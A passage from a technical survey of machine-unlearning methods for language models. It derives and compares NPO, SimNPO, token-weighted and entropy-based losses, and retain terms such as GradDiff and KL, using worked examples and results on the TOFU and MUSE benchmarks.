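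p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β · ln[p(y | x) ÷ p₀(y | x)] + β · ln Z(x)

A model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard description of choices between two options, people prefer y₊ with probability σ(R₊ − R₋), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t). The subtraction removes Z(x), which would be expensive to estimate. The DPO loss is the NLL of the choices people actually made:

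L_DPO(θ) = −average of ln σ(β ln r₊ − β ln r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the two answers' probabilities under the new model divided by their probabilities under the original.

The gradient raises the log-likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and both terms are multiplied by σ(β ln r₋ − β ln r₊). This factor is 0.5 at the start and approaches 0 once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

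A forget set supplies rejected answers but no preferred ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore deleted the r₊ term and rescaled the rest:

L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) · average of ln σ(−β ln r) = (2/β) · average of ln(1 + r^β)

where r is now the ratio for the forget-set answer. Deleting the term amounts to comparing the unwanted answer with an imaginary preferred one whose probability never changes.

### How the push fades

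Differentiating the NPO loss gives the GA gradient times a weight:

∇L_NPO = average of W · ∇ln p(y | x), with W = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

Before unlearning, r and W are both 1, so the first NPO step is exactly a GA step. The table shows how W falls for three values of β. A log-ratio (ln r) of −20 means the answer's NLL has risen by 20.

| ln r | W for β = 0.01 | W for β = 0.1 | W for β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
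| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| −20 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.000000004 |
| −50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | practically 0 |

The first column is close to plain GA. For small β, ln(1 + r^β) is approximately ln 2 + (β/2) ln r. Multiplying by 2/β gives (2/β) ln 2 + ln r, where ln r = ln p − ln p₀. Only ln p depends on the weights being trained, so the gradient approaches that of GA as β goes to 0.

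Unlike the GA loss, the NPO loss can't fall below zero. With β = 0.1, it starts at 13.9 and drops to 2.5 at a log-ratio of −20 and 0.13 at −50. But it reaches zero only if the answer's probability does, so NPO, like GA, has no natural stopping point. It also pushes the answer's probability below the retrained model's level, though more slowly than GA does.

### How much more slowly

As a rough calculation, suppose each GA step raises an answer's NLL by 1, so the NLL rises by 1,000 after 1,000 steps and by 10,000 after 10,000. If each step is multiplied by W with β = 0.1, the rises are about 53 and 76. Each step adds less as the answer becomes less likely, so the total grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.

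Zhang and colleagues proved a result of this kind for logistic regression with two classes. GA diverges linearly there too, whereas the distance that NPO moves the model is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. This is what they mean by exponentially slower divergence. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- the forget set has no more examples than the model has weights, and no example is a linear combination of the others;
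- the examples and the starting weights have bounded size, and the learning rate for NPO is at most 1;
- different examples are almost at right angles to each other, with inner products no larger than a constant divided by the size of the forget set.

The last condition doesn't suit text well, because twenty questions about the same author share a name and much of their wording, so their features surely overlap. The theorem confirms the effect of W in a setting where examples barely interact, but the damage to other answers comes from interactions between examples.

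A small experiment with synthetic data relaxed the condition. Both GA and NPO came close to the retrained model's predictions on 200 forget-set examples within 1,200 steps. On the 1,000 retain-set examples, GA then drifted from the retrained model without limit, even when combined with retain-set training. NPO with retain-set training drifted a little and levelled off.

### NPO on TOFU

In 2024, NPO clearly improved on older methods on the TOFU benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to test unlearning on each forget set, with ten passes through the data and five random seeds. Some older methods also passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.05 on the 1% set, but only variants of NPO passed on the 5% set. On the 10% set, NPO combined with retain-set training was the only method to pass while keeping most of the model's utility. The resulting model gave fluent but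 wrong answers to forget-set questions, much like a retrained model.

The scores come from the epoch when each method's forget quality peaked, and finding that epoch requires a retrained model. This matters less for NPO than for GA, because NPO's forget quality reached a plateau and stayed there. On the 1% set, GA's forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply.

They also extended TOFU to much larger forget sets. NPO with retain-set training was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50% it scored about 0.001 with the default weights but passed with a retain weight of 5, and at 90% it passed with a weight of 12. Model utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases. They calculated truth ratios on at most 300 questions, so a pass at these sizes means the two cumulative curves were never more than about 0.11 apart.

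Other groups have had mixed results with the same loss and model. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured a forget quality of 0.63 for NPO on the 5% set. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured about 0.00005. They used a different retain term from Zhang and colleagues and half as many passes. NPO is less fragile than GA, but its success still depends on the settings.

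### The trouble with the reference model

NPO measures forgetting by the distance from the original model, so the developer has to keep a frozen copy of that model during training. This becomes a problem when removal requests arrive one after another. Yuan and colleagues unlearned 1% of TOFU ten times in a row, each time using the latest unlearned model as the new reference. Utility fell to nearly zero within a few requests, although NPO had handled 10% in a single request. Resetting the reference returns W to 1 for every new forget set, however much the earlier rounds have damaged the model. Keeping the first model as the reference throughout stabilised utility, but the developer then has to store a model that still contains everything people have asked to remove.

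In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the reference model causes problems even for a single request. They call this reference-model bias and describe two effects.

NPO weights answers badly relative to each other. Suppose two answers both have an NLL of 20 now, but one was well memorised and started at 1, while the other started at 15. Their log-ratios are −19 and −5, so with β = 0.1 their weights are 0.26 and 0.76. NPO gives almost three times as much weight to the barely memorised answer, even if both still need to fall equally far to match the retrained model. On TOFU's 5% set, forget quality was close to zero for the most strongly memorised answers. It was also lower for the shorter half of the answers (0.58) than for the longer half (0.81).

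The other effect is that the weights become useful only after some utility has been lost. Every weight begins at 1, so the first epoch of NPO is much like GA, and this is when Fan and colleagues saw utility drop most.

Simply removing p₀ from W would turn NPO back into GA. Fan and colleagues instead replaced r with the length-normalised probability of the answer, following a similar change that other researchers had made to DPO. For an answer of T tokens, let q = p(y | x)^(1/T). The SimNPO loss is

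L_SimNPO(θ) = −(2/β) · average of ln σ(−(β/T) ln p(y | x) − γ)

The margin γ is normally 0, since larger values made utility drop faster. The loss is then (2/β) ln(1 + q^β), and its gradient is the GA gradient times

W′ = (1/T) · 2q^β ÷ (1 + q^β)

The weights now differ between answers from the first step. With β = 2 and the factor 1/T left out, a well-remembered answer with q = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.90, a half-remembered one with q = 0.5 gets 0.40, and one with q = 0.1 gets 0.02. The factor 1/T then reduces the weight of long answers, which Fan and colleagues believe are easier to forget.

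They tested both complaints on sequences of ten artificial states, where they could control length and memorisation separately. A small GPT-2 model learned retain-set sequences that moved among states 1 to 3, and two groups of forget-set sequences that moved among states 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. When one forget-set group had shorter sequences than the other, NPO did more damage to the retain set than SimNPO before the short sequences reached the retrained model's level. When the model had seen only one of the forget-set groups in training, NPO made it forget the two groups less evenly than SimNPO did.

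The gains on the standard benchmarks vary a good deal:

| Llama 2 7B | Original | Retrained | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%, forget quality | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU 5%, model utility | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU 5%, ROUGE on the retain set | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| MUSE news, forget-set knowledge | 62.9 | 33.3 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
| MUSE news, retain-set knowledge | 54.3 | 53.8 | 37.6 | 39.7 |

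In a test with a different model on the Harry Potter books in MUSE, SimNPO raised the retain-set knowledge score from 23.7 to 48.3, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model.

The forget-quality p-values on TOFU, 0.99 and 0.79, are both far above the threshold, so the difference between them is not evidence that one method forgets better. Zhai and colleagues got the opposite order on the same task, with 0.47 for SimNPO and 0.63 for NPO. The ROUGE scores are more worrying, because both methods nearly halved the overlap with correct answers on the retain set. Model utility still fell by only 0.04 or 0.05, partly because some scores on real authors and world facts went up.

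### Measuring the side effects of a step

Whether an update helps or harms depends on how its gradient lines up with the gradients of other data. Wang and colleagues measure this with a dot product that they call the G-effect:

G(D) = ∇NLL(D) · ∇L_forget

Each gradient descent step on L_forget changes the NLL on a dataset D by roughly −η · G(D), where η is the learning rate and G(D) is the G-effect on D. A good forget term therefore has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on everything else.

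Wang and colleagues traced the G-effect on the forget set and on other data over about 60 steps of unlearning TOFU's 5% set from Llama 2. With GA, the G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and the G-effect on other data fell almost as far. At −350,000, one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would, to first order, raise the NLL by 3.5. The layers nearest the input, which they associate with general knowledge, changed the most.

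The gradient with respect to the token's own logit is still the factor 1 − p from the previous section, which approaches 1 as p approaches 0, so it neither vanishes nor grows without bound. They blame the derivative of the logarithm for inflating the gradient, since ∇ln p equals ∇p ÷ p and p is small, but ∇p shrinks along with p.

Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), multiplies each token's log-probability by p^α, where p is the token's probability. If the weight is held fixed during each step, the gradient on the token's logit has magnitude p^α(1 − p). For α = 1, this is 0.09 at a probability of 0.9, rises to 0.25 at 0.5, and falls to 0.0099 at 0.01. WGA's gradient therefore shrinks as the token becomes unlikely, without the need for a reference model.

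The same analysis found that NPO's weights tended to be largest for examples whose unlearning did little harm to other data, which isn't apparent from its formula. The loss therefore does more than stop early. But many of those examples also contributed little to forgetting, and some examples whose unlearning was harmful got weights of around 0.5. Wang and colleagues got better results with their token-wise NPO (TNPO), which calculates W separately for each token from that token's probability under the new and original models.

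In tests with Llama 2 on TOFU's 10% set, a score of how much text the model had memorised began at about 0.83 for both the forget set and the retain set. NPO reduced it to 0.14 on the forget set and 0.13 on the retain set, so it damaged both about equally. TNPO reduced it to 0.02 on the forget set and 0.45 on the retain set, and WGA to 0.03 and 0.66.

TNPO did not improve forget quality on the 5% set. Its p-value was about 10⁻¹⁴, the same as before unlearning, even though memorisation of the forget set had fallen from 0.77 to 0.02. TNPO probably overshot, and forget quality penalises removing too much as well as too little. Wang and colleagues wanted to erase as much as possible rather than to match a retrained model.

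### One name in a long answer

Most of the words in an answer about a person are not ones the model is meant to forget. Suppose two of an answer's 20 tokens form a name and the other 18 are ordinary words such as "the author was born in". The original model gives each token a probability of 0.95. A retrained model would presumably still give the ordinary words high probabilities but give each name token only about 0.01. The table compares this outcome with a bad one, in which the name tokens stay likely and all the others become less likely. The NPO losses use β = 0.1.

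| | Each name token | Each other token | NLL of the answer | NPO loss on the whole answer | NPO loss on the name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Name forgotten | 0.01 | 0.95 | 10.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Name kept | 0.95 | 0.57 | 10.1 | 6.8 | 13.9 |

The loss on the whole answer is the same for both outcomes because it depends only on the product of the token probabilities. In the first step, each token's logit gets a push of 0.05, so ordinary words receive 90% of the total. W is still 0.57 once the model has forgotten the name, and training continues to push on all 20 tokens. A loss on the name alone distinguishes the two outcomes and never acts directly on the other words.

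Weighting tokens by their probability does not solve this problem. In the "name forgotten" row, TNPO with β = 1 gives the name tokens a weight of 0.02 and the ordinary words a weight of 1, since their probabilities haven't changed. It stops penalising the name at about the right time but keeps penalising the ordinary words. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) criticises both WGA and TNPO for weighting tokens by confidence alone and ignoring meaning. It uses the entropy of the model's prediction instead, on the view that uncertain positions carry more information.

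Restricting the loss to a few tokens also changes how quickly it saturates. With β = 0.1, the probabilities of two name tokens would each have to fall to about 10⁻⁸ before W dropped to 0.05. A higher β makes W fall sooner, and with β = 1, W is down to 0.0002 when each probability reaches 0.01. Wang and colleagues' tuned settings fit this pattern, with β = 0.5 for NPO on whole answers and β = 4 or 5 for TNPO.

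### Choosing the tokens

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, tried two ways of finding the sensitive words. The first was to ask ChatGPT to mark them. The second was to hide each word in turn from DistilBERT, a small language model, and treat the word as sensitive if DistilBERT could not guess it. Only the second was practical for the MUSE books, where a single forget-set sample has about 175,000 words.

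Restricting NPO to the marked words was not enough to preserve model utility. On TOFU's 5% set, ordinary NPO cut utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and the restricted version still cut it by 74%. Zhou and colleagues found that the NLL of the unmarked words also rose, even though the loss no longer included them, because all the words depend on the same weights. The late saturation calculated above may have made this worse.

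They made two changes. One adds ordinary training on the unmarked words of the forget-set answers. The other replaces NPO with a loss on the marked tokens' logits:

L = (2/β) · average of ln(1 + exp(−β · d))

where d is the average amount by which those logits have fallen since the start. NPO can reduce a token's probability by raising the logits of other tokens, as in the squeezing effect, whereas this loss acts directly only on the logit of the unwanted token. Its gradient fades in the same way as NPO's. One weakness is that subtracting the same amount from every logit lowers this loss without changing any probability, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee forgetting.

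The combination made Llama 2 forget all three TOFU forget sets, with forget quality above 0.9 on each, and the model kept about 70% of its utility even on the 10% set. The result on MUSE news is harder to interpret. With retain-set training, the privacy score was −6.1, close to the target, but the model still scored 54.7 for knowledge of the forget set, compared with 63.7 before unlearning and 31.7 after retraining.

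Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, score answer tokens without a second model. They hide the nouns in the question and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. A name should become much less likely when the question's subject is hidden, while the probability of "the" should hardly change. Each token's score is 70% this change and 30% the entropy of the prediction, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The loss either covers only the highest-scoring tokens or weights all tokens by score.

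Their theoretical argument is that if two of 20 tokens carry the information to forget, and every token adds independent noise of the same size, then dropping the other 18 leaves the signal intact and shrinks the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. This assumes that gradients from ordinary words contribute nothing to forgetting on average, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

### Learning which tokens matter

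The retain set can also show which tokens are sensitive. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) classify a token as specific to the forget set if a model can stop producing it without getting worse at the retain set. Suppressing an invented author's name does not hurt performance elsewhere, but suppressing "was" does. Testing every token separately would require a full training run for each, so their method, ATWU, learns during unlearning which tokens are specific to the forget set.

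A small scorer takes the model's internal representation of each token and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies that token's forget loss. Every score starts at 0.5. Training alternates between updating the model's weights and the scorer's. The scorer learns to give high scores where the forget loss can fall without conflicting with the retain loss. One penalty fixes the average score, which stops the scorer from setting every score to the same extreme. Another pushes each score towards 0 or 1.

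Yüce and colleagues also changed WGA so that training differentiates the weight along with the logarithm. For each token, the loss is

ℓ = p^β · ln p

This function has its minimum at p = e^(−1/β), which is 0.14 for β = 0.5 and 0.00005 for β = 0.1. Below that probability, the gradient reverses and training raises the token's probability again. The developer can therefore choose where the probability stops falling, which neither GA nor NPO allows. But a single β sets the same target for every token, while a retrained model's probabilities would differ from token to token.

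The learned scores reached 75 on a measure of how well they match labels marking the sensitive words in TOFU answers, where random guessing gets 50. Entropy and a simple rule that selects nouns reached 67 to 68. The model's own confidence, which WGA relies on, got 33, worse than guessing. Ordinary words are usually the easiest to predict, so high confidence tends to select the wrong tokens.

WGA nevertheless did better than several methods with more accurate scores. To find out why, Yüce and colleagues tested the choice of tokens separately from the choice of loss, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and TOFU's 10% set. They measured the percentage drop in a judge model's score for forget-set answers, minus the percentage drop on the retain set.

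| Source of token weights | Plain GA | Saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |
| Learned scores | 27.2 | 58.5 |

WGA, with no information about which words were sensitive, scored 41.5. Perfect knowledge of the sensitive words helped no more than saturation alone, but combining the two helped far more than either. Also putting the learned score into the exponent, so that training penalises uncertain tokens less, raised the score from 58.5 to 78.1. These are single runs, and the method gained less on the smallest forget sets, where the scorer has little to learn from, but the gap between the columns is too large to dismiss. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that better token selection did not fix a loss that kept pushing down the answer's probability for too long.

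### Aiming for a flat distribution

All the losses so far lower the probability of a particular answer but don't specify where that probability goes. If it all moves to one other token, the model is as certain as before. In the three-token example from the previous section, the entropy was 0.38 while the model remembered "Historical" and 0.55 when it had almost forgotten it. After three more GA steps, the entropy was 0.12 because the probability of "Romance" had reached 0.974.

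An entropy-maximising loss makes uncertainty itself the target. Yuan and colleagues minimise the divergence between the model's prediction at each position and a uniform distribution over all K tokens in the vocabulary:

L_ME(θ) = average over tokens of KL(P_t ‖ uniform) = average of (ln K − entropy of P_t)

The gradient of the entropy loss with respect to the logit of token i is p_i(ln p_i + H), where H is the entropy. In the almost-forgotten state, "Historical" has a probability of 0.010, "Romance" 0.792 and "Fantasy" 0.198. A step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the logit of "Romance" by 0.25 and raises those of "Fantasy" and "Historical" by 0.21 and 0.04, whereas GA would raise the logit of "Romance" further. The entropy loss lowers the logit of whichever token dominates, and its updates stop once all tokens are equally likely, because the gradient is then zero.

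Yuan and colleagues chose that end point because a model with random weights makes roughly uniform predictions and contains no information about the forget set. They apply the loss to the question's tokens as well as the answer's, unlike the methods that train on answers only. In their most realistic test, they unlearned 20 real people from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with ordinary retain-set training in each case. The first two columns are their own combined scores for forgetting and for answers about other people. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz.

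| | Forgetting | Utility on other people | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GA | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The entropy loss also kept utility stable over repeated unlearning requests, which NPO with a changing reference model had failed to do. The entropy loss needs no reference model, and its end point stays the same across requests.

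However, a uniform distribution is far from what a retrained model would produce. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it gives every token, even "the", an NLL of 10.4, so the 20-token answer above would have an NLL of about 207 instead of 10. The loss makes sense for a developer who wants uninformative output, but it raises the NLL too far if the aim is to match retraining.

Zhai and colleagues confine the flattening to a few places. Their method, PALU, acts on only the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase, on the reasoning that a model that doesn't begin a name won't finish it. At each of these positions, it takes the 5,000 tokens that the original model rated highest and pulls their logits towards a common value c:

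L = average over those tokens of (z_i − c)²

Applying this to the top token alone reduced the model's utility to nearly 0.0001, probably because the probability moved to a close substitute. Applying it to the whole vocabulary was barely better than applying it to 5,000 tokens. Setting c to the average of all the model's current logits worked better than using the value for a uniform distribution, which disturbed the model too much. *BLADE* similarly uses a milder target by limiting entropy to a value below the maximum.

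On TOFU's 5% forget set, PALU reached a forget quality of 0.71 with Llama 2 and 0.92 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Utility was 0.624 and 0.616, respectively, compared with 0.628 for both original models. PALU applies no forget loss to the later tokens of each sensitive phrase, so it depends on nobody supplying the beginning of the phrase.

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether someone could recognise forget-set examples by their loss after PALU. Their score is 1 if the forget-set examples are always more likely under the model than comparable unseen examples, and 0 if they are always less likely. For Llama 3.1, the original model scored 1.00, the retrained model 0.36 and PALU 0.14. PALU had made the forgotten answers usually less likely than text the model had never seen, so an observer could still pick them out.

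## Keeping performance on the retain set

A forget term changes weights that the model also uses for other answers, so most unlearning losses include a retain term to limit the damage. The usual choices are standard training on retain-set answers and a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Both help, but with either one, the combined loss still doesn't train the model to match one retrained without the forget set.

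### Gradient difference and the KL term

Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent (GA) on the forget set. Maini and colleagues give the two parts equal weight:

L_GradDiff(θ) = average NLL on the retain set − average NLL on the forget set

For every forget-set example, they draw one retain-set example at random, which keeps to TOFU's limit on computing cost.

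The KL retain term uses the original model's prediction as the target instead of the correct answer. If p₀ is the original model's distribution over the next token and p is the new model's, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(i) · ln[p₀(i) ÷ p(i)]

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. The retain term averages it over the token positions in the retained text, which requires a frozen copy of the original model or a record of its predictions.

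Ordinary training makes the correct answer more likely, while the KL term preserves the original model's whole distribution, including its uncertainty and mistakes. Suppose the question is about a retained author who writes romance. The table shows how one training step with a learning rate of 1 changes the logits, first for an undamaged model and then for one that unlearning has damaged.

| | Romance (correct) | Fantasy | Historical |
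|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change from ordinary training | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Change from the KL term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged prediction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Change from ordinary training | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Change from the KL term | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The KL term has no gradient until the model's predictions on the retain set change, so the first step of GA with a KL term is a plain GA step. After that, the KL term only pulls the model back towards its original predictions. Ordinary training keeps pushing the probability of "Romance" towards 1, which can improve the model's answers but can also overfit it to a small retain set. The KL term also has a drawback: if the original model gives a forgotten name some probability in the middle of a retained text, the term helps to preserve that probability.

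The order of the two distributions also matters. Yao and colleagues put the original model first, which penalises the new model for giving very little probability to tokens the original might have produced. Suppose unlearning changes the prediction above to 0.899, 0.001 and 0.1, so that "Fantasy" has almost disappeared. The divergence is 0.88 with the original model first and 0.22 with the new model first. The second value is lower because each token is weighted by the new model's probability, so a token the new model has stopped predicting has almost no effect.

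### Choosing the retain data

Yao and colleagues found that ordinary training on normal prompts did not preserve performance well and that the KL term worked best, though they give no figures for the comparison. They also found that the retain data should have the same format as the forget data. If the forget set contains questions and the retain set contains book text, the model can learn to give nonsense answers to anything that looks like a question. They therefore paired harmful questions with factual questions from TruthfulQA, and the Harry Potter text with text from other books.

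Matching the format does not rule out every shortcut. In Yao and colleagues' work on hallucinations, the forget set consisted of deliberately misleading questions and the retain set of straightforward ones, and they relied on this difference to help the model tell the sets apart. A model trained this way might answer any misleading question with nonsense, including ones it could have answered correctly. Their utility test would miss this because its questions come from TruthfulQA, as the retain set's do.

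*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) builds retain sets that give the model fewer shortcuts. Their questions range from topics closely related to the forgotten subject to distant ones, and the training questions have the same sentence structure as those in the forget set. In one test, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model had to forget the Challenger disaster, training on this data improved every method except RMU, which acts on the model's internal representations instead of its likelihoods. The wider range of questions also revealed damage that an earlier test had missed because it measured retention on the training examples.

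The amount of retain data may matter less than its content. *RA²* (2026) cut its retain data from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25 and showed each one 20 times as often. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied between 52.9 and 56.6 with no steady decline, and the score was 56.0 with the smallest set. This is evidence only about general knowledge, because scores for topics close to the forgotten ones rose on one measure and fell on another.

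Retain data can also be too close to the forget set. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) used a version of TOFU whose retain set included paraphrases of the forget-set answers, and this made unlearning harder. This is unsurprising, since the retain term then raises the likelihood of the same facts that the forget term is making less likely. Only GradDiff and the paper's own method improved both forgetting and retain-set performance.

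### TOFU's first baselines

When Maini and colleagues introduced TOFU in 2024, they tested GA, GradDiff, GA with the KL term, and a refusal loss. They ran each for five passes through the forget set on Llama 2 and the smaller Phi-1.5.

On the 1% set, the models kept their utility, but no method made them forget enough. Forget quality stayed below 0.001 for Phi and never exceeded 0.01 for Llama 2. No method reached the 0.05 threshold, even after ten passes. But training was very short, since five passes over 40 questions in batches of 32 come to at most ten updates. Zhang and colleagues later got some older methods past the threshold on this set, so the failure was probably due in part to the settings.

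On the larger sets, some models reached high forget quality, but their utility fell sharply. Some produced gibberish after only two passes, even when training included retain data. A Llama 2 model trained with the KL term generated this answer to a question about an invented author's future plans: "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..."

Retain data helped, since GradDiff outperformed GA and differs from it only in the retain term. But as GradDiff unlearned the 5% set, word overlap with the correct answers still dropped sharply on the retain set, which the term was meant to protect. It dropped less on questions about real authors and hardly at all on general facts, so the damage was worst on the data closest to the forget set. The limit on compute may have contributed, because with five passes over 200 forget-set questions, training could use at most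 1,000 of the 3,800 retain-set questions.

GradDiff and the refusal loss also followed a zigzag path. Utility first dropped while forget quality rose, then recovered while forget quality declined. Maini and colleagues attribute this to an unstable balance between the two parts of the loss.

More recent results for GradDiff still depend heavily on the setup. In *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026), GradDiff reduced the probability of the forget-set answers to about zero with Llama 2 on the 5% set, but ROUGE on the retain set fell from 0.98 to 0.42. In the same paper, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the 10% set, utility stayed at 0.59, close to the original 0.60, but the forget-set answers still had a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.12 under the retrained model.

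### Why GradDiff overshoots

Even with perfect optimisation, GradDiff would not produce the retrained model. Let R be the retain set's contribution to the training loss and F the forget set's. The original training minimises R + F, and retraining minimises R alone. GradDiff minimises

R − ρF

where ρ is the weight on the forget term. A larger ρ has the same effect as a smaller weight λ on the retain term. Retraining corresponds to ρ = 0 and the original training to ρ = −1, so any positive ρ sets a target beyond the retrained model.

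An example with a single weight, θ, shows how far beyond. Let the retain loss be ½(θ − 1)² and the forget loss ¼(θ − 2)². The retain data alone favour θ = 1, and the forget data favour θ = 2. Training on both gives θ = 1.33, and retraining gives θ = 1. For GradDiff, setting the derivative to zero gives

(θ − 1) − (ρ/2)(θ − 2) = 0, so θ = (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ/2)

| | θ | Distance from retrained | Retain loss | Forget loss |
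|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| GradDiff, ρ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GradDiff, ρ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| GradDiff, ρ = 1.5 | −2 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 |
| GradDiff, ρ ≥ 2 | no minimum | | | |

With ρ = 0.5, GradDiff ends exactly as far from the retrained model as it started, but on the other side. With equal weights (ρ = 1), it ends three times as far away. The forget loss keeps rising as ρ grows, which looks like better forgetting, but the retrained model's forget loss is only 0.25. At ρ = 2, the upward curvature of the retain loss and the downward curvature of the subtracted forget loss cancel out, and the combined loss has no minimum at this or any larger ρ.

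GradDiff passes through 1, where the retain loss is lowest, as it moves from 1.33 to 0. A developer could stop there, but ordinary training on the retain set would reach the same point without a forget term. In a language model with billions of weights, the path from the original model may never pass through the retrained one. The problem is also worse with the NLL than in this example, because the NLL has no upper limit. If a model can keep lowering the probability of the forget-set answers without much harm to the retain set, the GradDiff loss has no minimum for any positive ρ.

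### The gap in a model with many weights

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derived the general formula for linear regression. For any data *a*, the difference between the outputs of GradDiff and those of the retrained model is

gap = (ρ/n) · K_af · (I − (ρ/n) · K_ff)⁻¹ · e_f

Here n is the number of training examples, I is the identity matrix, and e_f contains the retrained model's errors on the forget set. The two K matrices measure leverage, which is how strongly a change aimed at the forget set affects particular outputs:

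- **Forget self-leverage, K_ff,** is high when the forget-set examples are unlike anything in the retain set. It sits inside the inverse, so it can amplify the gap on any data.
- **Retain cross-leverage, K_rf,** is the form K_af takes when *a* is the retain set. It measures how much of a change aimed at the forget set carries over to retain-set outputs.

In the one-weight example, leverage divided by n is 0.5. The error is −1 because the retrained model predicts 1 where the forget data have 2. With ρ = 1, the gap is 0.5 × (−1) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = −1, so θ moves from 1 to 0, as in the table.

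In general, the gap disappears only if ρ is zero or the retrained model predicts the forget set perfectly. NPO and SimNPO multiply the errors in this formula by their own weights, which can shrink the gap but does not remove it.

To compare loss with behaviour, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and made it forget one digit. GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and a projection method all ended with an NLL of about 4.4 and an accuracy of zero on the forget set. However, the typical distance between their logits and the retrained model's varied about 58-fold, from 0.009 for SimNPO to 0.032 for NPO, 0.038 for GradDiff and 0.509 for the projection method.

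SimNPO came closest to the retrained model because its β of 2.5 shrank its weights to about 0.0001, which switched off the forget term. NPO used β = 0.1 and behaved much like GradDiff. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two methods' β values, their behaviour swapped too.

The formula is exact only for linear regression. For other models, it is an approximation that holds near the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues also estimated leverage for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU before unlearning. The estimates gave some indication of which retain-set examples would change most, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49. Simpler measures, such as the loss on each example, did about as well, and the estimates did not predict the size of the gap.

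### When the two sets depend on each other

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the failures of gradient ascent to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. In the logistic-regression example in the section on gradient ascent, retraining slightly raises a feature's weight, while GradDiff lowers it.

That reversal depends on how the penalty on large weights scales. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues keep the penalty fixed relative to the average loss per example, so removing examples makes the remaining ones count for more. Zhao and colleagues keep it fixed relative to the total loss. Under their convention, the figure that sets the feature's weight falls from 0.210 to 0.200 after retraining and to 0.190 under GradDiff with ρ = 1. GradDiff therefore moves towards the retrained value at first and then past it, as in the one-weight example. GradDiff eventually moves away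 from the retrained model under both conventions, but every step is harmful only under the first.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also considered retain examples that rely mainly on one feature and forget examples that rely mainly on another, with a small overlap. GradDiff's solution was still worse than leaving the model unchanged over a wide range of overlaps and forget-set sizes.

They also constructed a case in which later training on the retain set might not repair the damage. A small classifier has 14 examples at four positions on a line:

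| Position | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| Examples | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The original model classifies 13 of the 14 examples correctly and gets only the single example at position 3 wrong. Two of the four examples at position 4 must then be forgotten. Retraining without them gives the same boundary and classifies 11 of the remaining 12 correctly. Under GradDiff, the loss terms for the two forgotten examples cancel those for the two retained examples at position 4, so position 4 no longer affects the loss. The best boundary for the other ten examples misclassifies both retained examples at position 4. This boundary is also a local minimum of the retain loss, so further training on the retain set might not move the model away from it.

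In one set of experiments with image classifiers, training on the retain set let a few runs on one forget set improve forgetting without breaking the model. These runs used about 25% as much compute as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data. When the forget set held the most influential training examples, no run showed any sign of successful unlearning.

### Searching for a better balance

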